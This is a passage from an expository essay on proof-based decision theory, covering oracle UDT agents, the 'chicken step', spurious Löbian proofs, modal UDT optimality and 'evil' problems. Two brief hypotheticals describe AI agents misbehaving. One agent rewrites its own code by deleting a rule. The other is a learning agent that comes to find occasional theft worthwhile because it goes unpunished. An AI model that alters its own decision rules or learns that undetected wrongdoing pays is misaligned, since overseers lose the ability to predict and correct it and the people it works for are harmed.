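| Rank | Is A() ≠ 1 provable? | Is A() ≠ 2 provable? | A returns | U returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | yes | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | no | yes | 2 | 1,000 |
| 2 and above | no | no | 1 | 1,000,000 |

At rank 0 every answer is "yes", so the chicken step returns the first action it tests, which is 1. The only rank below rank 1 is rank 0, where A() ≠ 1 is false and A() ≠ 2 is true, so at rank 1 the chicken step returns 2.

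At rank 2, each action has occurred at some lower rank, so neither A() ≠ 1 nor A() ≠ 2 is provable, and the agent goes on to compare utilities. The implications "A() = 1 ⇒ U() = 1,000,000" and "A() = 2 ⇒ U() = 1,000" are both true at ranks 0 and 1. An implication that gives action 1 any other utility is false at rank 0, and one that gives action 2 any other utility is false at rank 1. The agent therefore compares 1,000,000 with 1,000 and returns 1. The answers are the same at every higher rank.

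PA proves both of the useful implications, since they are true at every rank. It doesn't prove A() = 1, because that is false at rank 1. But A() = 1 is true from rank 2 upwards, so the agent does one-box, and PA+2, which is far weaker than ZFC, proves it.

If A tests two-boxing first, it returns 2 at rank 0 and 1 at every other rank. PA+1 is then enough to prove that the agent one-boxes. At rank 1 the agent one-boxes because of the chicken step, and at higher ranks because one-boxing pays more. The order of testing changes which systems can prove the agent's action, but not the action itself.

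The method also covers agents with more than two actions, which one commenter in 2011 did not know how to handle. The chicken step uses rank 0 for the first action tested, rank 1 for the second, and so on. With k actions, the chicken step ends after rank k − 1, and the agent compares utilities from rank k upwards. The chicken step can therefore return the third action tested only if PA+2 is inconsistent, and the fourth only if PA+3 is.

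In Newcomb's problem, the actions at ranks 0 and 1 don't affect the two implications, which follow from the code of U. When U depends on what is provable, the actions at low ranks can change which counterfactuals PA proves.

The calculation settles after finitely many ranks if A and U make a fixed, finite set of queries about provability. As the rank rises, an answer can change from "yes" to "no" but never back, because a rank where the statement fails remains below all later ranks. If every answer is the same at two neighbouring ranks, the answers stay the same at all higher ranks. With m queries, the answers stop changing by rank m. An ordinary computer can therefore work out what the agent does in such a problem, even though it could not run the agent.

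The model must also describe the actual program, not just one possible solution, or *fixed point*, of a circular definition. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved in 1975 that, if every self-reference lies inside a box, a fixed point exists and can be written without self-reference. All fixed points of the same definition are provably equivalent. *A primer on provability logic* extends this uniqueness to arithmetic. If PA proves that two arithmetical statements satisfy the same definition of this kind, it also proves them equivalent. Two oracle agents with different source code therefore take the same action if PA can prove that both follow the three steps in the same universe and test the actions in the same order.

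## What goes wrong when the agent does not contradict proofs about itself

Without the chicken step, the oracle agent only finds a provable utility for each action and returns the action with the highest utility. PA may prove that the agent avoids some action, and therefore prove every possible utility for that action. The agent keeps whichever utility it finds first.

In the choice between $5 and $10, this can cost the agent $5.

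### The Löbian derivation

Suppose the agent has a list of possible utilities for each action. It asks the oracle about them in order and keeps the first one that gets a "yes". For taking $5 the list begins with 5, and for taking $10 it begins with 0. Benson-Tilsen shows how PA can then prove that the agent takes $5. The asterisks mark the steps that require PA to know the agent's search order:

1. PA proves A() = 5 ⇒ U() = 5 from the code of U.
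2. PA can confirm that it proves this.
3. (*) PA therefore proves that the agent records 5 as the utility of taking $5.
4. Now suppose that PA proves A() = 5. Then it also proves A() ≠ 10.
5. It follows that PA proves A() = 10 ⇒ U() = 0, because the antecedent is false.
6. (*) The agent therefore records 0 as the utility of taking $10.
7. The agent compares 5 with 0 and returns 5.

PA can carry out steps 4 to 7 itself, so it proves □(A() = 5) → A() = 5. By Löb's theorem it proves A() = 5, and since PA is sound, the agent takes the $5.

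Step 6 requires that a proof of "A() = 10 ⇒ U() = 0" exists, and PA must also prove that the agent reaches this statement before any other provable statement about taking $10. If the starred steps were available for every search order, the same argument with the bills swapped would prove A() = 10, and PA would be inconsistent.

The linear model gives the same result. At rank 0 the oracle answers "yes" to every query, so the agent records a utility of 5 for taking $5 and 0 for taking $10, and takes $5. At rank 1 the agent has not taken $10 at any lower rank, so "A() = 10 ⇒ U() = 0" still counts as provable, and the agent takes $5 again. The same happens at every higher rank.

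### A default action and a dishonest helper

A default action can have the same effect as a search order. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that takes $10 unless it finds a proof that taking $5 leads to x and taking $10 leads to y, with x greater than y. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes $5 the utility is 5, and if it takes $10 the utility is 0". If P is provable, a long enough search finds a suitable proof and the agent takes $5, which makes P true. PA can verify this reasoning, so P is provable by Löb's theorem, and the agent takes the $5 if it has enough time to search.

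The proof can also come from outside. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out the danger, has a separate program Q supply the agent with a proof. The agent checks it, and if it is a valid proof that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Action 1 pays 5 and any other action pays 10. Q searches for a proof of this statement:

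X: if A returns 1, the utility is 5, and if A does not return 1, the utility is at most 5.

If Q finds a proof of X, A returns 1. Both halves of X are then true, the second because its antecedent is false. By Löb's theorem X is provable, so Q does find a proof. The proof is valid, so the agent finds no errors when it checks it, and takes the 5.

An agent therefore cannot rely on a proof searcher just because all its proofs are valid. Slepnev adds that a spurious proof can also lead an agent to the right action. If the other branch of U runs a long computation and then returns 0, the agent may take the 5 because it finds the short spurious proof, and never find the long genuine one.

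### Predicting the agent from its search order

Benson-Tilsen worked out exactly what an agent of the first kind does when it has finitely many actions and the utility depends only on which one it returns. The universe is also *transparent*, meaning that for every action, PA proves some statement of the utility that follows from it. The agent tests utilities in a fixed order for each action and breaks ties by taking the higher-numbered action.

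The only numbers that matter for each action aᵢ are its true utility uᵢ and the first utility fᵢ that the agent tests for it.

**Lemma 4.1.** For each action aᵢ, the agent records either fᵢ or uᵢ.

*Proof.* By transparency, PA proves that aᵢ leads to uᵢ. If the agent recorded some other number, PA would prove two different utilities for aᵢ. As in Lemma 2, PA would then prove that the agent does not take aᵢ, and hence prove every utility for aᵢ, including fᵢ. The agent would therefore have stopped at fᵢ.

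PA can prove this lemma and so use it in Löbian arguments. Say that one number *beats* another if it is higher, or if they are equal and the tie-breaking rule favours its action. Action aₖ *dominates* aᵢ if both uₖ and fₖ beat fᵢ.

The agent never takes a dominated action. Suppose that aₖ dominates aᵢ and that PA proves the agent does not take aᵢ. The agent then records fᵢ for aᵢ. For aₖ it records uₖ or fₖ, and both are greater than fᵢ, so the agent does not take aᵢ. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent does not take aᵢ. The argument does not use the true utility of aᵢ.

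An action is *safe* if it dominates every better action and no worse action dominates it. By Theorem 4.5, exactly one action is safe, and the agent takes it. To see why the chosen action must dominate the better ones, suppose the agent takes aₖ although aᵢ is better. PA is sound, so the agent has recorded uₖ for aₖ. It must have recorded fᵢ for aᵢ, because aᵢ would have won with uᵢ, and uₖ must beat fᵢ. If fᵢ beat fₖ, then a proof that the agent does not take aₖ would make the agent record fₖ and reject aₖ. By Löb's theorem, PA would have such a proof, and the agent would not take aₖ, which contradicts the assumption. So fₖ also beats fᵢ, and aₖ dominates aᵢ.

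The theorem gives a simple way to predict which action the agent takes. Of any two actions, the better one wins unless the worse one dominates it. This relation is transitive, so we can find the agent's action by going through the actions once and keeping the winner of each comparison.

In the choice between $5 and $10, the agent fails only if taking $5 dominates taking $10. In the following table, 100 is the largest utility on either list, and the agent breaks ties by taking $10.

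| First utility tested for $5 | First utility tested for $10 | Does taking $5 dominate? | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | yes, 5 is higher than 0 | $5 |
| 100 | 0 | yes, 5 and 100 are both higher than 0 | $5 |
| 5 | 10 | no, 5 is lower than 10 | $10 |
| 100 | 100 | no, 5 is lower than 100 | $10 |

The agent can do even worse with more options. If there is also a $1 bill, and the agent first tests a utility of 1 for taking that bill and 0 for taking either of the other two, then taking $1 dominates both alternatives, so the agent takes it.

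In the last row, the agent first asks whether each action provably leads to 100. Neither bill is worth that much, so the oracle can say "yes" only if PA proves that the agent does not take that bill. The agent would then take it and make the theorem false, so this never happens if PA is sound, and the agent goes on to find the true utilities. Testing the largest utility first therefore has the same effect as the chicken step. If there is no largest utility, the agent can start with a symbol ∞ that U never returns. The oracle then says "yes" exactly when PA proves that the agent does not take the action, which is what the chicken step checks.

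**Corollary 4.6.** The only search order that guarantees the best available utility is one that, for every action, first tests the upper limit of the possible utilities, or ∞ if there is no upper limit.

*Proof.* Let aᵢ be the action with the lowest first-tested utility, fᵢ, and suppose fᵢ is below some possible utility y. If another action aₖ yields y, then aₖ dominates aᵢ, since fₖ also exceeds fᵢ. The agent then does not take aᵢ, however much utility aᵢ yields.

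The last step requires that aᵢ can yield more than y, which can fail if there is a highest utility. Suppose the only possible utilities are 0, 5 and 10. An agent with two actions can test 10 first for action 1 and 5 first for action 2. Since action 2 wins ties, action 1 dominates it only if action 1 yields 10, and then there is no higher utility for the agent to miss. With unlimited utilities, there are no such exceptions.

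### Why every optimal agent needs the rule

Corollary 4.6 compares different search orders for one design of agent. A later theorem covers many designs at once. In that theorem, the agent learns about the universe only from a *consequences oracle*, which answers whether PA proves A() = a ⇒ U() = u for any a and u. The agent can use the answers in any way, as long as it always halts.

In a transparent universe, if PA proves that the agent does not take an action, the oracle answers "yes" to every utility for that action. Otherwise it answers "yes" to exactly one. A *consequence profile* lists, for each action, that single utility, or a blank if the oracle answers "yes" to all of them. A table that gives an action for each profile can describe an agent of this kind.

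The theorem shows how to find the agent's actual choice from the table:

1. Start with the profile in which every action is blank.
2. Look up the action that the agent takes given this profile.
3. Fill in the true utility of that action and look up the agent's action again.
4. Stop as soon as the agent repeats an action.

The repeated action is the agent's real action, and the last profile gives the oracle's real answers. The procedure matches the calculation by ranks because each profile gives the oracle's answers at one rank, and an action stops being blank once the agent has taken it at some lower rank.

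The next table shows the procedure applied to the agent that tests 5 and 0 first, and to an agent with the chicken step that checks $5 before $10.

| Profile: $5, $10 | Agent without the chicken step | Agent with the chicken step |
|---|---|---|
| blank, blank | takes $5 | takes $5 |
| 5, blank | takes $5 again, stop | takes $10 |
| 5, 10 | never reached | takes $10 again, stop |

The first agent never gets a useful answer about the $10 bill because, for every utility u, the oracle correctly answers that PA proves that taking $10 yields u.

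A corollary of this theorem is that the chicken step is necessary. The argument considers all universes that look up the agent's action in a table of utilities, where utilities can be arbitrarily large whole numbers. If the agent repeats an action in one of these universes while another action, b, is still blank, the calculation has not used b's utility. Changing the table so that b has the highest utility therefore leaves the calculation unchanged, and the agent takes the same action instead of the best one.

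An agent that is optimal in all of these universes must therefore take a blank action, one that PA proves it does not take, whenever it reaches a profile with blanks. Once the profile is complete, it must take the action with the highest utility. It can vary only the order in which it checks the actions. It always starts with the same action, but the utility of that action may determine which one it checks next.

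This condition concerns what the agent does, so the agent's code need not contain the chicken step as a separate instruction. For example, the condition holds for the agent that tests ∞ first. Modal UDT, a version of the agent written as formulas of provability logic, also has no explicit chicken step.

### The assumptions behind the necessity result

The most restrictive assumption is that the agent learns about U only through the consequences oracle. An agent that could read U's code would not need the chicken step in these universes, because it could read the utilities directly from the table. Even with an oracle for PA, if the utility depends only on the action, the agent could avoid the problem by asking what *any* program that returns a would receive, instead of what follows if it returns a itself. Benson-Tilsen points this out, but wants to understand agents that can recognize copies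 of themselves by deduction, and such agents have to reason about their own output. The result therefore covers only agents that evaluate actions through provable implications about themselves, and shows that they need the chicken step.

The agent is also required to halt on every possible profile, including profiles that the oracle never produces, although halting on the profiles that come up in the procedure would be enough. It is unclear whether an agent that fails to halt on some of the profiles that do come up could still be optimal in all the simple universes.

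Unlimited utilities matter here for the same reason as in Corollary 4.6. If 10 is the highest possible utility and the agent has already found an action that yields 10, it can repeat that action and leave the rest blank without losing any utility.

Assuming transparency does not weaken the conclusion. Every universe that looks up utilities in a table is transparent, and an agent that fails in one of these is not optimal in general. But the assumption limits the method for predicting the agent, because transparency often fails when several agents use provability oracles.

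### Does the agent sabotage its self-knowledge?

Benson-Tilsen was not entirely satisfied with the chicken step, because the agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its knowledge of itself. Humans don't seem to need such a step. *Embedded Agency* observes that a person can know they will take the $10 and still consider taking the $5. They may even make an absurd prediction, such as that they would have to be blind to take the $5, but this does no harm because they take the $10 anyway.

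The third row of the table of search orders describes such an agent. PA proves that it takes $10, and it does. The proof is harmless there because the first utilities on the agent's lists happen to be suitable. With different lists, PA can instead prove that the agent takes $5, and the agent then takes $5 and has no way to discover its mistake. The chicken step stops the agent's choice from depending on which utilities happen to come first.

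Nesov defends the rule by treating the agent's own formal system as a predictor. If a program can simulate a predictor, it can evade that predictor by checking what it concludes and doing the opposite. The predictor may then be unable to make predictions about the program's behaviour, though those predictions are not necessarily wrong. An agent has a reason to evade its own formal system in this way, because spurious counterfactuals arise when that system can rule out an action.

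The chicken step does little harm, because PA can still prove what follows from each action. Nesov notes that in the prisoner's dilemma, both players would suffer if their decisions became unpredictable in every respect. To cooperate, they need proofs of statements such as "if I cooperate, the other player cooperates", and the chicken step does not prevent these proofs.

A reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested a way to keep the self-knowledge. The agent would rank everything it knows, start from the assumption A() = a, and add the other items in order, discarding any that led to a contradiction. The source code of A would come last, so the agent would discard it before anything about the rest of the universe. Slepnev liked the ranking idea but replied that nobody knew how to obtain "U except for A", which would require finding every copy of A in U. The chicken step does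 not require finding them.

Benson-Tilsen took his results as some small evidence that an agent may have to cripple its self-knowledge if it knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. He saw this as a reason to study agents that do not know all those consequences.

### The rule as a guide to conduct

If PA is sound, the oracle agent's chicken step never triggers, and it affects the agent's choice only by limiting what PA can prove. The same rule sounds reckless as advice to a person, who would have to do anything they were certain they wouldn't do.

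An agent that sometimes acts on a rule to contradict predictions about itself can learn the wrong lesson from doing so. *Embedded Agency* considers a learning agent that takes a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do, so that it gains experience of every option. Suppose such an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. An occasional theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer could not foresee it and would see little point in punishing a one-off event. The agent would then learn that stealing is worthwhile, even though it would not get the job if it stole as a regular policy. This objection applies to the oracle agent only indirectly, since it does not learn from experience and never carries out such an experiment.

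### Would the agent delete the rule?

Benson-Tilsen also left open whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the chicken step. A small example shows why this is hard to settle. Suppose A chooses whether to keep or delete the step, and its successor then chooses between $5 and $10. If A deletes the step, the successor is the flawed agent that tests 5 and 0 first, and PA proves that it takes $5. If A keeps the step, the successor takes $10, but PA cannot prove this, because at some low rank the successor's chicken step returns $5.

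Suppose A checks Keep first in its chicken step, and the successor checks $10 first. At rank 0, A returns Keep and the successor takes $10. At rank 1, where a successor with the rule would take $5, A returns Delete. So whenever A returns Keep, the utility is 10. PA proves "A() = Keep ⇒ U() = 10", and A keeps the rule.

If the successor checks $5 first instead, it takes $5 at rank 0. At rank 2, A finds a utility of 5 for both options. If ties go to Delete, A deletes the rule and ends up with $5. If ties go to Keep, A returns Keep at rank 2 and the utility there is 10, which contradicts the 5 at rank 0. From rank 3 onwards, Keep has no provable utility, and A fails. So whether A keeps the rule depends on the order of checking, which doesn't affect what the successor actually does.

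In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when updateless agents have no incentive to modify themselves. Their first theorem shows that an agent that chooses a whole policy at once never strictly prefers one that includes self-modification, if a policy's utility depends only on the outward behaviour it produces. This is because the agent can choose a policy that produces the same behaviour without self-modification.

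The theorem does not settle whether the oracle agent would keep the chicken step, because it deals with expected utility maximizers that have no such rule. A self-modification in this framework forces particular responses to particular observations, whereas deleting the chicken step changes the procedure that selects the policy. An agent that is indifferent between keeping and deleting the rule might also delete it. The agent evaluates a policy by conditioning on the statement that it follows that policy, which works only if it does not already know that it follows a different one. In a proof-based agent, the chicken step prevents this knowledge.

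For agents that choose each response separately, the results need stronger assumptions. One is that the agent can estimate the value of its own later choice as well as if it already knew that choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and consider the assumption a weakness of their proof. In the Keep and Delete example, A has no such knowledge of its successor, because PA cannot prove that the successor will take the larger bill.

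### Evidence that is not a proof about the action

Another objection is that the chicken step checks only for proofs about the agent's action, while an agent might learn what it will do from something correlated with the action. For example, suppose an agent pictures a number just before choosing it, and at no other time, and brain scans show that it will picture 5. If it takes $10, it must first also picture 10, which contradicts the fact that it pictures only one number. From this contradiction, the agent can derive any utility for taking $10, although the derivation does not start from a proof that the agent does not take $10. The same argument works if a proof that a reliable predictor predicts $5 replaces the brain scan.

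As it stands, this argument fails against the oracle agent. If S proves that the agent pictures 5, that taking $10 requires picturing 10, and that the agent pictures only one number, then S also proves that the agent does not take $10. The oracle detects any such proof, however indirect, so the chicken step returns $10. At least one of the three premises is therefore false. *Embedded Agency* makes a similar point that if someone always does the opposite of what a predictor tells them, the predictor either is inaccurate or does not share its prediction.

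The objection is stronger against agents without an oracle. An agent with a limited search might find the contradiction about the mental picture and act on it before finding the proof about its action. Evidence short of proof is also a problem, because a scan that makes the agent 99% certain to take $5 never triggers a rule that responds only to proofs.

The example reflects a more general complaint that the chicken step is a patch that rules out one kind of contradiction without explaining how to construct counterfactuals. The step ensures that a sound S proves at most one utility for each action. However, neither the optimality proof nor the necessity result establishes that the agent would really have received that utility if it had taken that action.

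## Decision problems in which the agent is provably optimal

The 2011 argument guarantees the best choice only if S proves a utility for every action, which has to be checked for each combination of agent and universe. A later theorem assumes a condition on the decision problem alone. To state it, Slepnev, Fallenstein and others replaced the agent program with formulas of provability logic and called the result modal UDT.

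### Actions and outcomes as formulas

Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2017) in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, begins with an agent that has a single yes-or-no choice. Let A be the statement that the agent acts, and O the statement that the outcome is good. The agent acts exactly when PA proves that acting leads to the good outcome:

A ↔ □(A → O)

A appears on both sides, but on the right only inside a box, so the ranks settle its truth value. What the agent does depends on O:

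- If O is true in any case, or if O is A itself, PA proves the implication and the agent acts.
- If O is ¬A, the agent acts at rank 0, where everything is provable, and at no higher rank. In reality it does not act, so O is true.
- If O is false in any case, the agent again does not act, and acting would not have helped.

So the agent gets the good outcome whenever that is possible. Slepnev calls this "logical causality" because A brings about O, even though both are timeless statements of arithmetic. Abram Demski thought the name was too broad, since the method handles what-if questions about the agent's actions but not ones such as "what if π were 3?".

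With more options, the formulas A₁ to Aₘ state which action the agent takes, and U₁ to Uₙ state which outcome occurs, from best to worst. PA must prove that exactly one formula in each list is true. Two sets of equations connect the lists:

Aᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(U₁, …, Uₙ)

Uⱼ ↔ Pⱼ(A₁, …, Aₘ)

The formulas T are the decision theory and the formulas P are the decision problem. P may mention the agent's action anywhere, because a universe program can run the agent. T may mention the outcome only inside boxes, because an agent that ran its own universe would start an endless loop of calls.

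Substituting the second set of equations into the first leaves equations about the A's alone, and every A on the right is inside a box. De Jongh and Sambin's fixed-point theorem therefore applies. For a single equation p ↔ φ(p), Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* states it as

GL ⊢ ⊡(p ↔ φ(p)) ↔ ⊡(p ↔ H)

where H is the closed solution and ⊡X means "X and □X". For several equations, one can solve the first, substitute the solution into the others and continue, much as in school algebra. Every decision theory thus has a definite action, and gets a definite outcome, in every decision problem of this kind.

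*From halting oracles to modal logic* gives a mechanical way to turn an oracle program into such formulas. A program that queries the oracle once for each action-outcome pair can receive 2^(mn) patterns of answers. Running the program on each pattern shows which action it returns, and the formula for an action lists the patterns that produce that action. PA proves that the program's output satisfies the resulting equations, so the closed solution describes what the program does.

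Mihály Bárász and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a program that evaluates such solutions for agents playing the prisoner's dilemma, and Fallenstein and Soares added modal UDT to it. On one version of Newcomb's problem, the program's result contradicted a proof they had worked out on a whiteboard, and the mistake was in the proof.

### Searching from the best outcome down

Modal UDT consists of the formulas that describe this loop:

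```
def A():
    for outcome in outcomes:      # best to worst
        for action in actions:
            if Provable("A() == action ⇒ U() == outcome"):
                return action
    return default
```

Soares and Fallenstein use the same loop, with the first action as the default. As in their version that chooses policies, the order of the outcomes replaces the chicken step, because PA would also prove that any action it ruled out leads to the best outcome. If PA is sound, it can therefore rule out an action only when the agent stops in the first round of questions at a different action that does lead to the best outcome.

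Either the agent gets the best outcome on its list, or PA cannot rule out any action and proves at most one outcome for each. Slepnev at first wrote that spurious implications would never be provable. Fallenstein corrected this in the discussion of cousin_it's post, using the example of the $5 and $10 bills. If the agent tests the $10 bill first, PA immediately proves that taking it leads to $10. PA therefore proves that the agent takes the $10, and also proves the spurious but harmless implication that taking the $5 would lead to $10.

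Adding an outcome that nobody can get restores the original agent's behaviour, just as testing ∞ first did for Benson-Tilsen's agents. In Newcomb's problem, such an outcome is $1,001,000, the amount for taking both boxes when the big one is full. The agent acts at each rank as in the earlier table if this outcome is at the top of the list, but if it is left out, the agent one-boxes at every rank, and PA can prove that it does.

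By the time of this discussion, Slepnev could not remember why the chicken step had been necessary. Fallenstein guessed that nobody had seen the alternative in 2011, when the agent looked for only one utility per action. Fallenstein had heard about the implicit version from Will Sawin, who, as far as Fallenstein could recall, attributed it to Slepnev.

### Problems where only the action matters

Fallenstein's theorem covers decision problems that are *provably extensional*, which means that PA can prove that any two agents taking the same action get the same outcome. In symbols, with **a** and **b** standing for the actions of two agents:

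GL ⊢ (**a** ↔ **b**) → (P(**a**) ↔ P(**b**))

Extensionality makes precise the idea of a "fair" problem, one that rewards agents for what they do and not for how they decide. A problem that gives a prize if PA *proves* that the agent takes action 1 is not extensional. For example, one program might always return 1, while another returns 1 if PA is consistent and 2 otherwise. Both return 1, but PA can prove this only of the first, so only the first gets the prize.

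A problem is provably extensional if its formulas mention the agent's action only outside boxes. The formulas may still put boxes around other statements, so an action's outcome can depend on difficult facts about provability.

In an extensional problem, each action i has one true outcome f(i), which is what a program that always returns i would get. Every agent that takes action i gets f(i), so no agent can do better than the best of these outcomes.

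To find out what f is, the agent may need a system from higher up the tower of consistency axioms that starts with PA. For n of 1 or more, PA+n amounts to PA with the single axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥, where □ⁿ stands for n boxes in a row. Questions about these systems need no new symbol, because PA+n proves ψ exactly when PA proves that the axiom implies ψ:

"PA+n proves ψ" is □(¬□ⁿ⊥ → ψ)

At rank r, this formula is true if ψ is true at every rank from n to r − 1. When r ≤ n, there are no such ranks, so the oracle answers "yes" to every question about PA+n.

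**Theorem.** For every provably extensional decision problem, there is a number n₀ such that, for every n ≥ n₀, modal UDT using PA+n gets the best outcome any agent can get.

*Proof.*

1. For each action i, the statement "a program that always returns i gets f(i)" is a true closed formula, so it is true at all sufficiently high ranks. Let n₀ be a rank from which these statements are true for all the actions. If n ≥ n₀, PA+n proves all of them.
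2. PA proves that if the agent takes action i, it gets the same outcome as the program that always returns i. PA+n therefore proves "A() = i ⇒ U() = f(i)" for every i.
3. The agent stops at the latest when it reaches the best of the outcomes f(i), because PA+n proves that some action leads there.
4. PA+n is sound, so the implication on which the agent acts is true. The agent gets the outcome it was asking about when it stopped, which is at least as good as the best f(i). No agent can get a better one.

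Step 2, the only step that connects the agent with other programs, requires extensionality. The extensionality must be provable, because a true but unprovable connection would give the agent no implications to find. Step 4 requires soundness, because a false implication could lead the agent to a bad action. Step 1 requires the outcomes to be formulas of provability logic. If the outcome depended on whether ZFC is consistent, and ZFC is in fact consistent, no PA+n could prove which action is best.

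*Third-person counterfactuals* reports that when Kenny Easwaran visited Fallenstein and Soares for two days, they were surprised to quickly prove a first version of the optimality result, for agents with a limit on proof length. Fallenstein's first version for modal UDT added the whole table of true outcomes to PA as an axiom, which comes close to giving the agent the answer. Paul Christiano then suggested comparing modal UDT with a single rival. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves that modal UDT does at least as well as any other decision theory if modal UDT's formal system can prove which action the other theory takes and what outcome it gets.

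Fallenstein and Herreshoff replaced the special axioms with consistency. According to a comment on the same post, Fallenstein also checked that the result should hold for an agent with an explicit chicken step.

The agent does not work out n₀, so someone has to choose n beforehand. A programmer who calculated n₀ would learn the best action from the same calculation and could write a constant program instead. But the programmer does not need to choose a separate n for each problem. If the formulas of a problem contain at most k different boxed statements, these reach their final truth values by rank k, so PA+k is strong enough. One agent can therefore be optimal in every provably extensional problem up to a given complexity.

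### A reward that depends on consistency

PA alone is not always enough, as the following example shows. Suppose action 1 leads to the good outcome and action 2 to the bad one if PA is consistent, and the reverse if PA is inconsistent. The problem is provably extensional because the agent's action appears only outside boxes, and action 1 is the right choice because PA is consistent.

The calculation shows that PA proves something about at least one action here, so the agent does not fall back on its default. Both agents in the table test action 1 first.

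| Rank | Is PA consistent? | Agent using PA | Agent using PA+1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | action 1, bad | action 1, bad |
| 1 | yes | action 2, bad | action 1, good |
| 2 | yes | action 1, good | action 1, good |
| 3 and above | yes | action 2, bad | action 1, good |

At rank 0, the agent using PA takes action 1 and gets the bad outcome, so PA does not prove "action 1 is good" at higher ranks. At rank 1, the agent has not yet taken action 2, so "action 2 is good" counts as provable. The agent takes action 2 and again gets the bad outcome. At rank 2, neither action is provably good, so the agent checks whether an action is provably bad. It has taken action 1 only at rank 0, where the outcome was bad, so "action 1 is bad" is provable. The agent takes action 1 and gets the good outcome, so PA does not prove "action 1 is bad" at any higher rank.

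From rank 3 on, the only implication the agent can prove is that action 2 leads to the bad outcome, so it takes action 2 and never uses its default.

The agent using PA+1 ignores rank 0, the only rank where action 1 is bad. It proves that action 1 leads to the good outcome, so it takes action 1. Here n₀ is 1, as predicted from the count of boxed statements.

An agent using PA can still choose correctly if it tests action 2 first. It then takes action 2 at ranks 0 and 1, and does not take action 1 until rank 2. By then action 1 leads to the good outcome, so PA proves "action 1 is good". The theorem does not rule out success below n₀, but success there can depend on the order in which the agent tests the actions.

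*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* describes an "escalating" version of the agent, which moves from PA+n to the stronger PA+(n+1) each time a proof search fails. Later searches can then rely on the consistency of the earlier systems, and so can prove that the earlier searches failed. This does not help here if the agent starts with PA and tests action 1 first. It tests whether action 1 is good only once, using PA, and that search fails. It then uses the stronger systems to test other implications. At ranks 0 to 3 it takes actions 1, 2, 1 and 2, like the agent using PA, and then keeps taking action 2.

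### "Evil" problems

The number n₀ has to depend on the problem, because every decision theory fails in some extensional problem. The idea comes from *Problematic Problems for TDT*, by the LessWrong user drnickbone. TDT is timeless decision theory, a forerunner of UDT developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky.

In drnickbone's first problem, a predictor simulates a TDT agent facing the same problem. It puts $1,000,000 in the big box if the simulated agent one-boxes and nothing if it two-boxes. A real TDT agent knows that its choice matches the simulated agent's, so it one-boxes and gets $1,000,000. An agent following causal decision theory takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

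In the second problem, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in whichever of ten boxes a TDT agent is least likely to choose, breaking ties in favor of the lowest-numbered box. A TDT agent does best by choosing at random, which gives it a 10% chance of getting the money. Any other agent can work this out and take box 1.

Fallenstein formalized the idea as an "evil" problem, which can be defined for any decision theory T. The outcome depends on which action T takes in that same problem. An agent that takes the same action as T gets the second-best outcome, and an agent that takes a different action gets the best. This definition is circular, but the fixed-point theorem applies because T mentions outcomes only inside boxes. T's action becomes a fixed closed formula, so the problem refers to the actual agent only outside boxes and is provably extensional. T therefore always gets the second-best outcome,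 while a program that always returns some other action gets the best.

The optimality theorem still holds, because a stronger version of modal UDT can beat the evil problem of a weaker one. In its evil problem with two actions and two outcomes, modal UDT using PA takes action 1 at rank 0, action 2 at rank 1 and action 1 from rank 2 upwards. PA+2 can prove that modal UDT using PA takes action 1, so an agent using PA+2 finds a proof that action 2 leads to the best outcome and takes it. The PA+2 agent has its own evil problem, in which it takes action 2 at rank 3 and action 1 at all other ranks. An agent using PA+4 can beat that problem, and the sequence continues indefinitely.

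### Is it a fault to fail them?

Several readers of *Problematic Problems for TDT* thought the problems proved little, because anyone can make a decision theory lose by writing that theory into the problem. One reader imagined a copy of TDT with an irrelevant difference in its code. The copy can tell that it is not the simulated program, so it takes both boxes and wins. Another pointed out that every agent except TDT has the extra information that it is not in the simulation.

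The problems drnickbone posed pass Yudkowsky's proposed test of fairness, under which an agent's outcome may depend only on what it does or is predicted to do. Small differences in code do not solve the general difficulty, because each variant has its own evil problem. If the variants treated each other as unrelated programs, they would also stop cooperating with each other in the prisoner's dilemma. The best suggestion drnickbone had heard was to change the definition of fairness to exclude these problems.

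In a variation that treats both theories alike, the predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a TDT agent or an agent following causal decision theory, and fills the big box if the simulated agent one-boxes. The TDT agent one-boxes and gets $500,000 on average, while the causal agent two-boxes and gets $501,000. If the TDT agent also two-boxed, both would get $1,000. The reader who described this case concluded that the best an agent can do is not always the best that any agent can do. Another reader replied that the causal agent is still making a mistake, because if it one-boxed, the big box would always be full and it would get $1,000,000.

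Christiano's version of the theorem suggests that modal UDT loses only when it lacks knowledge. A rival can beat modal UDT in an extensional problem only if modal UDT's formal system cannot prove what the rival does and what it gets. In an evil problem, the rival's success depends on a fact about modal UDT's action that modal UDT's system cannot prove. A stronger system would prove this fact, but an agent using that system would be a different agent, with a different evil problem.

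Whether the agent counts as optimal also depends on what it is compared with. *Third-person counterfactuals* points out that the theorem is about whether *another agent* would have done better, not whether *this agent* would have done better with a different action. Fallenstein, Easwaran and Soares considered both questions and chose the first because it seemed easier, although the second seems to be what matters. If an agent in its own evil problem had returned a different action, that action would still have matched the prediction, and PA can prove that the agent gets the second-best outcome whatever it does. The agent has therefore not made a mistake by the second standard. This defence does not apply to the agent using PA in the consistency problem, because nothing in that problem predicts its action.

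## What the agent believes would happen if it acted otherwise

To judge whether this agent would have done better with a different action, we have to say what its universe would have been like if it had taken that action. The agent's decision procedure contains an implicit answer, because it compares actions using provable implications. The answer is strange for actions the agent rejects, and in some problems it leads the agent to a worse choice.

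### Counterfactuals as models of arithmetic

A *model* of PA is any collection of objects, with an addition and a multiplication, in which all of PA's axioms are true. The ordinary whole numbers form the standard model. Other models contain the ordinary numbers followed by extra elements, each larger than every ordinary number. By Gödel's completeness theorem, PA proves a statement exactly when it is true in every model. So "PA proves A() = a ⇒ U() = u" means:

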